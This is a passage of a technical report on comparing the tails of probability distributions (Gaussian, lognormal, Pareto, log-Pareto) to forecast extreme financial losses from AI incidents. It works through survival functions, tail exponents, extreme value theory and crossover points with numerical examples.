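# Comparing the Tails of Probability Distributions to Forecast Extreme Losses from AI

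## What the tail of a loss distribution is, and why its shape matters

The tail of a probability distribution covers values far larger than the typical one. In a loss distribution, these are the rare losses that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than an ordinary one. The shape of the tail describes how fast the probability of a loss falls as the size of the loss grows. Insurers, hydrologists and financial regulators have worked with tails for decades. Forecasters of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) also have to work with tails, but they have data on far fewer losses.

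The tail hardly matters for some quantities, such as human height. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) notes that an adult American man is about 180 cm tall, and that even the most extreme heights are within about a factor of two of that. The tail matters much more for city populations. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but this average is of little use because a large share of the population lives in cities thousands of times bigger than the smallest towns.

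Harms divide in much the same way. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of the online textbook AI Safety Book, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot attack many people at once, so the yearly toll depends on the number of attacks. A fire can spread from tree to tree without an obvious stopping point, so a few fires may account for most of the forest lost. A guess at the size of the next fire can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

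It is an open question which of these cases AI losses will resemble, and the answer has financial consequences. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), warns that without an effort to control extreme risks, losses could become heavy-tailed, with rare, severe events making up most of the expected loss.

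### What counts as a loss from AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident broadly in *Name it to tame it*, to include injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Some of these harms can be expressed as a number, such as a financial loss or a count of people affected. Reputational and psychological harm are harder to measure. A loss distribution requires numbers, so "loss" here means money or lives.

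A loss distribution also needs a unit, such as loss per event or loss per year. Loss per event is the total harm from one incident, while loss per year is the total harm from all incidents in twelve months. California's law on frontier AI (*California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduced in the archive AGORA, 2025) measures harm per event. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which an AI model does one of several listed things, such as evading its developer's control.

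Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, connect the two units with a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, each Z is the loss from one event, and X(t) is the total loss up to time t. In this model, events are independent and every loss comes from the same distribution. If r events happen in an average year and a share S of them cost more than some amount, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − e^(−rS), which is close to rS when rS is small. For example, if 20 events happen in an average year and one in a thousand costs over $1 billion, a loss that large happens about once in 50 years.

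For AI, r is unlikely to stay constant. Trout and colleagues cite an index of public incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, though they call the data noisy. From here on, this report uses the per-event distribution by default because it lets an analyst separate how bad an incident gets from how many incidents there are.

### Density, survival function and tail exponent

Two functions describe the same distribution. The density p(x) gives the probability of a loss near x, in the sense that p(x) dx is the probability of a loss between x and x + dx. The survival function S(x) gives the probability that a loss exceeds x:

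S(x) = Pr(X > x) = ∫ p(t) dt, taken from x to infinity

The survival function S(x) gives the probability that a loss exceeds x, called the exceedance probability. With x in millions of dollars, S(100) = 0.01 means that one event in a hundred costs more than $100 million. *Economic Networks* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2022) calls this function the "counter CDF" because it equals one minus the cumulative distribution function.

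The survival function gives the probability that a loss exceeds a given size, which is what a forecaster needs to know, and it is easier to read from data than a histogram. The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this with a million random numbers. Its ordinary histogram becomes very noisy on the right, where each bar is based on few draws. A cumulative plot avoids most of that noise because it counts all the draws above each value.

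Some tails form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Their survival function falls as a fixed power of the loss, S(x) ∝ x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and the line's slope is −α. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, which means ten times as rare when α = 1, a hundred times when α = 2, and only about three times when α = 0.5. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. Changing the currency or converting deaths to money at a fixed value per life doesn't change α, because both only rescale x.

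Published exponents are easy to misread because many papers report the exponent of the density, α + 1, instead of the tail exponent α. Clauset and colleagues do this, so their typical range of 2 to 3 corresponds to a tail exponent between 1 and 2. If a paper reports a density exponent of 2, then α = 1, and the fitted model makes a loss a hundred times as large 100 times as rare. A reader who mistakes the 2 for α will think it is 10,000 times as rare.

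Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. More often, as Clauset and colleagues note, the power law holds only above some threshold, x_min. An analyst fits the tail model to losses above the threshold and either describes the smaller losses another way or ignores them.

### The Gaussian, the lognormal and the power law

A Gaussian, or normal, distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has the density

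p(x) = exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))

The survival function of a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s has no simple closed form, so it is usually written S(x) = Q((x − m)/s), where Q(z) is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds z. The square in the exponent of the Gaussian's density makes the tail shrink quickly. The probability of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations is about 0.00135, and by six about 10⁻⁹. Because losses cannot be negative, a half-Gaussian suits them better. It is made by folding the negative half of a Gaussian centred on zero onto the positive half, which gives S(x) = 2Q(x/s) for x ≥ 0.

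A loss is lognormal when its logarithm is Gaussian. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of ln x,

p(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π)) and S(x) = Q((ln x − μ)/σ)

The same Q appears, but its argument now grows with the logarithm of the loss. Each tenfold increase in x adds a fixed 2.303/σ to the argument, whereas under a Gaussian centred on zero it would multiply the argument by ten.

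The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. For losses above x_min,

p(x) = α x_min^α / x^(α+1) and S(x) = (x_min/x)^α

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its survival function falls more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive constant k. The lognormal and Pareto distributions meet this condition, but the Gaussian does not.

### Why forecasters must extrapolate

Most recorded losses from AI are small compared with the ones that worry insurers and legislators. Trout and colleagues trace the public record from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company, Wolf River Electric, blames Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. For scale, they cite three disasters that AI did not cause. The CrowdStrike software outage of 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, the attacks of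 September 11, 2001, cost it about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost it about $20 trillion. They expect private insurers to cover almost nothing above $50 billion, which is roughly a thousand times the loss claimed in the Wolf River lawsuit.

Records of dollar losses from AI are also sparse, even for moderate losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which studies shocks that hit many users of an AI service at once, argues that historical losses are too few to measure directly how strongly extreme losses cluster. It concludes that models can be calibrated only by analogy with cloud outages and faulty software updates. According to Carpenter and colleagues, a deeper difficulty is that many possible harms have never happened, and analysts have not imagined some of them. They call inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem", and they propose that underwriters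 price hypothetical scenarios as well as recorded events.

Any probability for a billion-dollar AI loss is therefore an extrapolation. A forecaster chooses a family of distributions, fits it to the observed losses, and uses the fitted distribution to calculate the probability of a loss larger than any of them.

### Three models that agree up to $100 million

A made-up example shows how much the choice of distribution family matters. Suppose one event in ten costs more than $10 million and one in a hundred costs more than $100 million. With losses in millions of dollars, S(10) = 0.1 and S(100) = 0.01.

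A Pareto distribution with α = 1 and x_min = 1 satisfies both, since its survival function is simply 1/x.

To find the lognormal that exceeds 10 with probability 0.1 and 100 with probability 0.01, we solve for its parameters μ and σ. A standard Gaussian exceeds 1.2816 with probability 0.1 and 2.3263 with probability 0.01, so (ln 10 − μ)/σ = 1.2816 and (ln 100 − μ)/σ = 2.3263. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives σ = 2.3026/1.0447 = 2.204, and then μ = −0.522.

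A single half-Gaussian cannot do it. If it passes through S(10) = 0.1, it puts S(100) near 10⁻⁶⁰. A mixture of two can, and it has a natural reading: most events are of an ordinary kind, with a standard deviation of about $5.6 million, and a few are of a serious kind, with a standard deviation of $100 million. With weight 0.0315 on the serious kind,

S(x) = 0.9685 · 2Q(x/5.6) + 0.0315 · 2Q(x/100)

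At $100 million, ordinary events contribute almost nothing and serious ones contribute 0.0315 × 0.317 = 0.01. At $10 million, ordinary events contribute about 0.071 and serious ones about 0.029, for a total of 0.1.

| Loss exceeded | Pareto | Lognormal | Mixture of half-Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | about 0.00037 | about 5×10⁻²⁵ |
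| $10 billion | 10⁻⁴ | about 5×10⁻⁶ | effectively 0 |
| $1 trillion | 10⁻⁶ | about 4×10⁻¹¹ | effectively 0 |

For a loss of at least $1 billion, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophe, the Pareto and lognormal probabilities still differ by less than a factor of three. Under the mixture, such a loss is already practically impossible. At $10 billion the Pareto probability is 20 times the lognormal probability, and at $1 trillion it is more than 25,000 times as high. With twenty events a year, a trillion-dollar loss would occur about once in 50,000 years under the Pareto and about once in 1.3 billion years under the lognormal.

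This is hard to detect from the losses that produced the two statements. Between $10 million and $100 million, the three survival functions never differ by much more than a factor of two. In a record of a hundred events, each model predicts about ten losses above $10 million and one above $100 million. If that record had no billion-dollar loss, it would be only weak evidence against the Pareto, which gives a 90% chance of seeing none. The models differ more below $10 million, where the lognormal puts about 59% of events under $1 million and the Pareto puts none there. But a model's fit to small losses is weak evidence of its fit to large ones, which is why analysts fit tails above a threshold.

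Models that give similar probabilities for the losses seen so far can give very different ones for losses not yet seen. This can happen with real data too, because a lognormal can look like a power law over a limited range, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) simulated the problem by drawing samples from a lognormal with σ = 2.0, close to the one in the table, sorting the values above a threshold into bins, and testing whether a power law could have produced them. The test correctly rejected the power law only when a sample held more than about 300 values, and nobody has a list of 300 large AI losses with dollar figures.

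Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates beyond the data, is of limited help here. Its central result, which *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews, is that for a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold, suitably rescaled, approach a single family of distributions as the threshold rises. This family has survival function (1 + γy)^(−1/γ). A positive γ means a power law with α = 1/γ, and γ = 0 means an exponential. The Pareto in the table has γ = 1. The lognormal and the mixture both have γ = 0, yet their probabilities for a billion-dollar loss differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude. The result applies only at sufficiently high thresholds, and if the largest recorded loss is near $100 million, the data may fall well short of them.

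## How the families rank by tail heaviness

In the example above, the Pareto gives the highest probability of a trillion-dollar loss, followed by the lognormal and then the mixture of half-Gaussians. This order does not come from the particular numbers in the example. Far enough out, every power law lies above every lognormal, and every lognormal lies above every Gaussian. A single test shows this. A density f has a heavier tail than a density g if

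f(x)/g(x) → ∞ as x → ∞

If the ratio of f to g tends to infinity as losses grow, f has the heavier tail. For any factor, however large, losses beyond some size are then more than that many times as probable under f as under g. If the ratio tends to zero, g has the heavier tail. If it tends to a positive constant, the tails are equally heavy apart from that constant factor. Because the test describes only the limit, it does not show how large a loss must be before it is more probable under f, and that loss may be too large to matter.

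### Densities and survival functions

The test uses densities because the Gaussian and the lognormal have simple densities but no simple survival functions. Forecasters need the exceedance probability S(x), and the same ranking holds for it. If f/g goes to infinity, then for any constant M, f(t) is at least M·g(t) for every loss t above some threshold. Integrating both densities from any x above that threshold to infinity gives S_f(x) ≥ M·S_g(x), so S_f/S_g also goes to infinity. If f/g tends to a constant, S_f/S_g tends to the same constant by L'Hôpital's rule.

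The converse can fail. Let f(x) be proportional to (1 + sin x)/x² and g(x) to 1/x³. The density f touches zero once in every 2π units of loss, so f/g keeps returning to zero and has no limit. Integration averages out the sine, so S_f falls like 1/x, while S_g falls like 1/x². The ratio S_f/S_g therefore goes to infinity, and f has the heavier tail in the sense that matters to a forecaster. Losses that bunch at policy limits or round settlement figures could have this kind of uneven density. The standard families have smooth densities far out in the tail, and for them the two rankings agree.

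### The order from lightest to heaviest

The last three families are the exponential, the stretched exponential and the log-Pareto. The exponential has S(x) = e^(−kx). The stretched exponential is a Weibull distribution with shape β between 0 and 1, and has S(x) = exp(−(x/b)^β). The log-Pareto is the distribution of e^Y when Y is Pareto. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) derives its survival function, which for a Pareto starting at 1 is S(x) = (ln x)^(−a) for x above e. The log-Cauchy is the distribution of e^Y when Y is Cauchy, which has a power-law tail. Its survival function falls like 1/ln x, so it ranks with a log-Pareto with a = 1.

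A ratio goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does, so it is enough to subtract one log-density from the other. For each neighbouring pair, with the Gaussian centred on zero, the terms that decide the limit are:

| Heavier tail | Lighter tail | Deciding terms of ln(f/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Gaussian | x²/2s² − kx |
| Stretched exponential | Exponential | kx − (x/b)^β |
| Lognormal | Stretched exponential | (x/b)^β − (ln x)²/2σ² |
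| Power law | Lognormal | (ln x)²/2σ² − (α + μ/σ²) ln x |
| Log-Pareto | Power law | α ln x − (a + 1) ln(ln x) |

In every row the first term grows faster than the second, whatever the parameters. The square of x outgrows x, x outgrows x^β, any positive power of x outgrows (ln x)², and (ln x)² outgrows any multiple of ln x. A power law with α = 50 therefore has a heavier tail than a lognormal with σ = 50, though its probability of exceeding a given loss is higher only when that loss is extremely large. The rows combine into a single ranking because if f/g and g/h both go to infinity, f/h does too.

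Taking logarithms simplifies the ranking of the bottom half of the table. Since the logarithm is increasing, Pr(X > x) equals Pr(ln X > ln x), so ranking losses by their survival functions gives the same order as ranking their logarithms. The logarithm of a lognormal loss is Gaussian, and the logarithm of a log-Pareto loss is Pareto. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that the logarithm of a power-law loss has a tail of exponential type. Lognormal, power-law and log-Pareto losses therefore rank in the same order as Gaussian, exponential and Pareto tails, from lightest to heaviest.

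Between any two neighboring families on the list, there are distributions with intermediate tails. *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions* (Bladt and Yslas, 2021) defines a wider lognormal type, whose survival function is governed by exp(−λ(ln x)^γ) with γ above 1. The lognormal has γ = 2, and γ = 1.5 gives a tail heavier than any lognormal but lighter than any power law. At γ = 1 the expression becomes the power law x^(−λ), and below 1 it falls more slowly than any power of x.

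Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, show how stretched exponentials arise when light-tailed quantities are multiplied. The product of two independent exponential variables exceeds x whenever both exceed √x, so for k = 1 its probability of exceeding x is at least e^(−2√x), which falls more slowly than any exponential. With Gaussian variables, three factors are enough to produce a heavy tail. A loss equal to the number of customers affected times the harm to each can therefore have a heavy tail even if neither factor does.

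The log-Pareto is at the heavy end of the ranking, and its exceedance probability falls very slowly as losses grow. With a = 1, squaring the loss only halves the probability, from 0.072 at a million units to 0.036 at a trillion.

### Rules within a family

For two power laws, the density ratio is a constant times x^(α₂ − α₁), so the one with the smaller α has the heavier tail. For two lognormals,

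ln(f₁/f₂) = (1/2σ₂² − 1/2σ₁²)(ln x)² + (μ₁/σ₁² − μ₂/σ₂²) ln x + constant

The squared term dominates, so the lognormal with the larger σ has the heavier tail, whatever the values of μ. For example, a lognormal with a median loss of $1,000 and σ = 3 has a heavier tail than one with a median of $1 billion and σ = 2.9. The squared term vanishes only when the two σ are equal, and then the lognormal with the larger μ has the heavier tail.

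Under that tie-break, doubling every loss in a lognormal makes its tail heavier, because it adds ln 2 to μ. With σ = 2.204, as in the example above, the ratio of the doubled losses' density to the original density grows about tenfold for every ten-million-fold increase in the loss. Doubling every loss in a Pareto only multiplies the exceedance probabilities for large losses by a constant factor of 2^α.

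Two power laws with the same α need a closer look. In the broad definition that Taleb and most of the literature use, a power law is any distribution with

S(x) = L(x) x^(−α)

where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(cx)/L(x) → 1 for every positive c. A constant is slowly varying, and so is ln x. When α is equal, the ratio of the survival functions is the ratio of the two L's. If both are constants, as with two Paretos that start at $1 million and $5 million, the ratio stays fixed. For α = 1 it is 5 at every loss above $5 million, and neither tail is heavier by the test. If one L is constant and the other is ln x, the ratio goes to infinity and the logarithm decides the ranking. It does so slowly: at a million times the unit of loss, ln x is still only about 14.

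Taleb shows how the factor L approaches a constant by tabulating how many times rarer a loss becomes when its size doubles. For a Pareto with α = 2, this ratio is 4 at every size. For Student's t distribution with α = 3, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, the ratio is 4.9 when doubling from 2 units, 6.8 from 4 units and 7.9 from 20 units, close to its limit of 2³ = 8. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the ratio grows without limit, from 720 at 2 units to about 5×10¹⁰ at 4.

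The sum of several losses has the smallest tail exponent α among them, so the heaviest-tailed loss determines the tail of the total. If X has tail exponent α, then X^p has tail exponent α/p, because X^p exceeds y exactly when X exceeds y^(1/p). For example, if the length of an outage has α = 3 and its cost grows with the square of its length, the cost has α = 1.5.

### What authors mean by "heavy-tailed"

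Most people would call the Gaussian thin-tailed and the Cauchy heavy-tailed, Cook (2011) observes in a review of the book by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, but usage between these two is fuzzy. The mathematical definitions are precise:

| Term | Condition | Families above that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | No multiple of an exponential e^(−kx) stays above S(x) | Stretched exponential and everything heavier |
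| Long-tailed | S(x + y)/S(x) → 1 for every fixed y | The same |
| Subexponential | Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x)/S(x) → 2 for independent losses X₁ and X₂ | The same |
| Regularly varying | S(cx)/S(x) → c^(−α) for every c, with α > 0 | Power laws |
| Superheavy | ln X is itself heavy-tailed | Log-Pareto, log-Cauchy |

Every regularly varying distribution is subexponential, every subexponential distribution is long-tailed, and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. The reverse implications do not hold. However, Foss and colleagues consider heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential to be pathological, and practitioners are unlikely to encounter one.

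A distribution is long-tailed if a loss that has passed a very high level will almost certainly pass a slightly higher one. Under the Pareto with α = 1, a loss above $1 billion has a 99% chance of exceeding that level by another $10 million, and this chance approaches 100% as the level rises. Under an exponential with a mean of $100 million, the chance is 90% at every level.

When the sum of two losses from a subexponential distribution is very large, almost always one of them is very large and the other is ordinary. In Taleb's example, two people with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely each about 2.05 metres tall, but two people with a combined wealth of $36 million most likely have about $35,999,000 and $1,000. The chance of a very large annual loss is therefore about the number of events times the chance that one event is that large. With 20 events and the Pareto above, the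 chance of a total over $1 billion is roughly 20 × 0.001, or 2%. Taleb places the exponential on the border of the subexponential class, but it fails the standard condition because the ratio in the table is 1 + kx for two exponential losses, which grows without limit.

The word "subexponential" also has a nearly opposite meaning. In the theory of concentration inequalities, which machine learning draws on, a subexponential distribution is one whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential. This definition includes the Gaussian but not the lognormal.

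Authors disagree most about whether the lognormal is heavy-tailed. Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, reserve "heavy-tailed" for power laws, which excludes the lognormal. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) mentions this usage but adopts a broader definition that includes it. Taleb avoids both "heavy tails" and "long tails" as ambiguous and uses "fat tails" for power laws and other extremely thick tails. The meaning of "superheavy" is also unsettled. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) applies a similar term to distributions such as the log-Cauchy, under which one of two very large losses will typically still be far larger than the other, and leaves open how this relates to other definitions. So when Trout and colleagues warn that AI losses could become heavy-tailed, readers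 can't tell from the word alone whether to expect something like the lognormal or the Pareto of the earlier example.

The numbers reported for tails are similarly easy to confuse. Instead of α, some papers report the density's exponent, α + 1, as Clauset and colleagues do. Others report the shape parameter of extreme value theory, ξ = 1/α, which is larger for heavier tails. A tail with α = 1.25 has a density exponent of 2.25 and ξ = 0.8.

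### Which moments exist

The n-th moment of a loss is the expected value of Xⁿ. The first is the mean, and the variance requires the second. For positive losses,

E[Xⁿ] = ∫ n x^(n−1) S(x) dx, taken from 0 to infinity

For a Pareto, S(x) is proportional to x^(−α) above x_min, so the integrand there is proportional to x^(n−1−α), and its integral is finite only if n < α. A Pareto therefore has a finite mean only if α > 1 and a finite variance only if α > 2. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) gives a similar rule for power laws in the broad sense. Moments of order below α are finite and those of order above α are infinite, but the moment of order α can be either, depending on L. For example, if α = 1, the mean is infinite when L is constant but finite when L(x) = 1/(ln x)².

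The mean of a Pareto with α > 1 is α x_min/(α − 1). This equals 2 x_min at α = 2, 11 x_min at α = 1.1 and 101 x_min at α = 1.01, so a small error in α near 1 greatly changes the expected loss. When α ≤ 1, the expected loss is infinite. Any sample of losses still has a finite average, but as Taleb points out, these averages vary widely from sample to sample.

The Gaussian, exponential, stretched exponential and lognormal have finite moments of every order. The n-th moment of a lognormal is exp(nμ + n²σ²/2), which grows very fast with n. The lognormal in the earlier example has a mean of about $6.7 million and a standard deviation of about $76 million, but the Pareto that matches it at $10 million and $100 million has an infinite mean. A log-Pareto has no finite moments, whatever the value of a.

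Finite moments indicate a tail lighter than some power laws, but they cannot rank the lighter families against each other. They are also weak evidence about whether a distribution is heavy-tailed in the broad sense, because a heavy-tailed distribution can have finite moments of every order.

### The generalized Pareto distribution and ξ

The family that extreme value theory uses for losses above a high threshold u is called the generalized Pareto distribution. With a scale b included, the amount y by which a loss exceeds u has the survival function

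(1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is the shape parameter, written as γ in the previous section. A positive ξ gives a power law with α = 1/ξ, ξ = 0 gives an exponential, and a negative ξ gives a distribution with a largest possible value. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more (*Infinite-mean models in risk management*, 2024), which is equivalent to α being 1 or less.

The fit is exact for a Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss above u exceeds it by more than y is S(u + y)/S(u) = (1 + y/u)^(−α), which is the generalized Pareto form with ξ = 1/α and b = u/α. For other distributions, the generalized Pareto is the limit as u rises. According to *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008), Boris Gnedenko showed that this limit has a positive ξ exactly when the distribution is a power law in the broad sense.

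The lognormal is not a power law, because the factor by which a loss becomes rarer when its size doubles keeps rising. In the earlier example that factor is 1.8 at $10 million, 2.4 at $100 million and 8.5 at $1 trillion, whereas under a power law it would settle at 2^α. So ξ cannot be positive. To see why it is zero, take a simplified lognormal tail, S(x) = exp(−(ln x)²), and measure the excess over u in units of h(u) = u/(2 ln u), the scale that *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long Range Dependence* (2025) gives for this tail. A loss that exceeds u by t such units has the logarithm

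ln(u + t·h(u)) = ln u + ln(1 + t/(2 ln u)) ≈ ln u + t/(2 ln u)

Its square is (ln u)² + t plus a term that vanishes as u grows. Therefore S(u + t·h(u))/S(u) → e^(−t). This limit is exponential, so ξ = 0.

The excess over a high threshold is thus nearly exponential under a lognormal, but the scale of that exponential grows with the threshold. Under a true exponential, it stays the same. In general one can take h(u) = S(u)/f(u), the reciprocal of what actuaries call the hazard rate. When the hazard rate tends to zero, so that h(u) grows without limit, the distribution is heavy-tailed, as Foss and colleagues show. For the standard families, ξ is the limit of h(u)/u:

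| Family | Excess scale h(u), far out | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | s²/u, shrinks | 0 |
| Exponential | 1/k, constant | 0 |
| Stretched exponential | proportional to u^(1−β), grows | 0 |
| Lognormal | σ²u/ln u, grows | 0 |
| Power law | u/α, grows in proportion to u | 1/α |
| Log-Pareto | (u ln u)/a, grows faster than u | none |

Tails ranging from the Gaussian to the lognormal all have ξ = 0, so a value of zero doesn't show that a tail is light, and it can't be used to rank these families. The ratio h(u)/u can also approach zero slowly. For the lognormal in the example, it is still 0.83 at a threshold of $100 million and 0.33 at $1 trillion. At the heavy end, the log-Pareto lies outside the generalized Pareto family because its tail is too heavy for any finite ξ.

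### Pairs that the test cannot rank

The limit test gives only a partial order, meaning that some pairs have no ranking. Consider a loss of at least 1 unit with

S(x) = x^(−(1.5 + 0.5 sin(ln ln x)))

This is a valid survival function, because it starts at 1 and always decreases. Its exponent keeps moving between 1 and 2, more and more slowly as x grows. The ratio of its survival function to that of a Pareto with α = 1.5 is x^(−0.5 sin(ln ln x)), and the ratio of the densities is the same expression times a factor between about 0.53 and 1.47. As x grows, both ratios repeatedly become very large when the sine is near −1 and close to zero when it is near 1. They therefore have no limit, and neither distribution has the heavier tail. Nobody would choose this distribution as a loss model, and the problem doesn't arise among the standard families.

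Statisticians also rank tails by quantiles, comparing the losses that two models assign to the same probability instead of the probabilities they assign to the same loss. In one such ordering, X is at least as heavy as Y if X has the same distribution as an increasing, convex function of Y, which stretches large values more than small ones. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) uses this ordering to define "super-Pareto" losses, which are at least as heavy as a Pareto with α = 1 and always have an infinite mean. The ordering is also partial, and it depends on the whole distribution, not only the tail. *Convex combinations of random variables stochastically dominate the parent* (2024) gives an example of a distribution that can't be ranked against the Cauchy this way, because the function that turns one into the other is neither convex nor concave.

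Emanuel Parzen's approach classifies distributions by their tails alone. It takes the density at the loss that a fraction 1 − p of events exceed, and finds the power of 1 − p that this density follows as p approaches 1. For a Pareto the power is 1 + 1/α. For the Gaussian, the exponential and the lognormal it is 1, apart from slowly varying factors, so this classification groups these families the same way ξ does.

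Javier Rojo's ordering compares two tails by whether the ratio of their quantile functions stays bounded as p approaches 1. Like the density test, it ranks a power law as heavier than a lognormal, and a tail as heavier when α is smaller or σ is larger. The two methods differ on lognormals with the same σ but different μ. Their quantiles have the constant ratio e^(μ₁ − μ₂), so Rojo's ordering treats the tails as equally heavy, while the density ratio goes to infinity. If every loss doubles, the one-in-a-million loss also doubles, but under a lognormal the probability of exceeding a given threshold is multiplied by a factor that grows without limit as the threshold rises.

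## At what loss size the ranking takes effect

The ranking takes effect only above the crossover point, the loss above which the heavier-tailed distribution gives the higher exceedance probability. By the limit test, a lognormal with a median loss of $1,000 and σ = 3 has a heavier tail than one with a median of $1 billion and σ = 2.9, but their crossover point is 10¹⁸³ dollars. The second distribution therefore gives the higher exceedance probability for any loss that could actually happen.

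To find it, set the two survival functions equal:

Q((ln x − μ₁)/σ₁) = Q((ln x − μ₂)/σ₂)

Q always decreases, so the two arguments must be equal, and

ln x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁)/(σ₁ − σ₂)

The same formula works in powers of ten. The medians are 10³ and 10⁹ dollars, so the exponent of the crossover loss is (3 × 9 − 2.9 × 3)/0.1 = 183. It is so large because the two σ's differ by only 0.1. Power laws with similar α also cross only at very large losses. A Pareto with α = 1.9 that starts at $1 million overtakes one with α = 2 that starts at $5 million at about 10²⁰ dollars.

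### A lognormal against a Pareto

A lognormal and a Pareto usually have no such formula, and the equation needs a numerical solution. Take a lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 2, and a Pareto with α = 2 and x_min = 1. The crossover point solves

Q(ln x / 2) = x^(−2)

| Loss exceeded | Lognormal | Pareto | Lognormal ÷ Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0107 | 10⁻⁴ | 107 |
| 1,000 | 2.8×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 276 |
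| 10,000 | 2.1×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 206 |
| 100,000 | 4.3×10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 43 |
| 1 million | 2.5×10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 3.8×10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.04 |

The Pareto has the heavier tail, but the lognormal gives the higher probability at every loss in the table up to 1 million. The curves cross at about 1.76 million times the Pareto's threshold, where both probabilities are about 3×10⁻¹³.

The equation also has a solution at x ≈ 1.56. All Pareto losses are above 1, but only half of lognormal losses are, so the Pareto's tail probability starts out higher and the lognormal's soon passes it. A numerical solver can return either solution, but the crossover point is the larger one.

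The densities provide a check on it. Setting them equal gives a quadratic in ln x,

(ln x)²/8 − 2 ln x + 2.305 = 0

whose larger root is ln x = 14.75, or about 2.5 million. Beyond that loss the Pareto density stays above the lognormal density, so the Pareto survival function must already be the higher one there. The crossover point therefore can't lie beyond 2.5 million.

The crossover's location depends mostly on σ. Here the lognormal's median equals the Pareto's threshold, so substituting z = (ln x − μ)/σ turns the equation into Q(z) = e^(−ασz). When ασ is below about 1.8, this has no solution, and the Pareto is higher at every loss. When ασ is large, z is close to 2ασ, so the crossover is at roughly e^(2ασ²) times the threshold.

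| σ | α | Crossover, in multiples of x_min | Probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 million | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 million | 3×10⁻¹³ |
| 3 | 2 | 7×10¹⁴ | 2×10⁻³⁰ |

With σ = 1, the ranking takes effect at losses small enough to appear in a record of a few hundred events. With σ = 3 and α = 2, it never matters in practice. For the earlier example of a power law with α = 50 and a lognormal with σ = 50, the loss at which the tails cross has more than 100,000 digits.

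### The local exponent

The reason for the late crossover is that a lognormal falls slowly at first and then more and more steeply. The local exponent, the slope on log-log axes with its sign reversed, measures this. The logarithm of the lognormal density is

ln f(x) = −ln x − (ln x − μ)²/2σ² + constant

Differentiating with respect to ln x and reversing the sign gives the local exponent of the density:

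1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

A Pareto density has the exponent α + 1 at every loss, so α should be compared with (ln x − μ)/σ². *A Model for Stock Returns and Volatility* (2013) gives a formula for the survival function's local exponent. In the notation used here, it is φ(z)/(σQ(z)), where φ is the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the tail, this exponent is slightly larger than (ln x − μ)/σ². At a loss of 1,000 in the worked case, the two values are 1.85 and 1.73.

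Neither value levels off as losses grow. The local exponent of a power law usually does so beyond what Taleb calls the "Karamata point", where L(x) becomes practically constant, but a lognormal has no such point.

In the worked case, the local exponent of the lognormal's survival function rises from 0.40 at a loss of 1 to 2, the Pareto's α, at a loss of about 1,900. Up to that loss, the lognormal falls more slowly than the Pareto, and the ratio of its probability to the Pareto's rises to about 290. Beyond it, the lognormal falls faster, but the loss has to grow almost another thousandfold before the two probabilities are equal. A lognormal can therefore fall faster than a power law and still give a much higher probability.

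### Lognormals that pass for power laws

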